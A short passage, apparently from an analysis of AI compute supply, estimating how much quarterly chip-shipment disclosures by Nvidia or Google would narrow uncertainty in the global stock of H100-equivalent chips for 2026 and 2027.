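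The most useful single disclosure would be Nvidia's quarterly shipments by chip model. Using the illustrative figures above and assuming independent errors, it would cut the uncertainty in the world stock at the end of 2026 from ±8.2 million H100e to ±5.2 million, or by 37%. The same disclosure from Google would cut it by 13%. Nvidia's figures would narrow the range for 2027 less, because most of that uncertainty is about chips that haven't been made yet. But an analyst could use them to calculate Nvidia's revenue per chip, which is needed to convert its revenue outlook into a number of chips.
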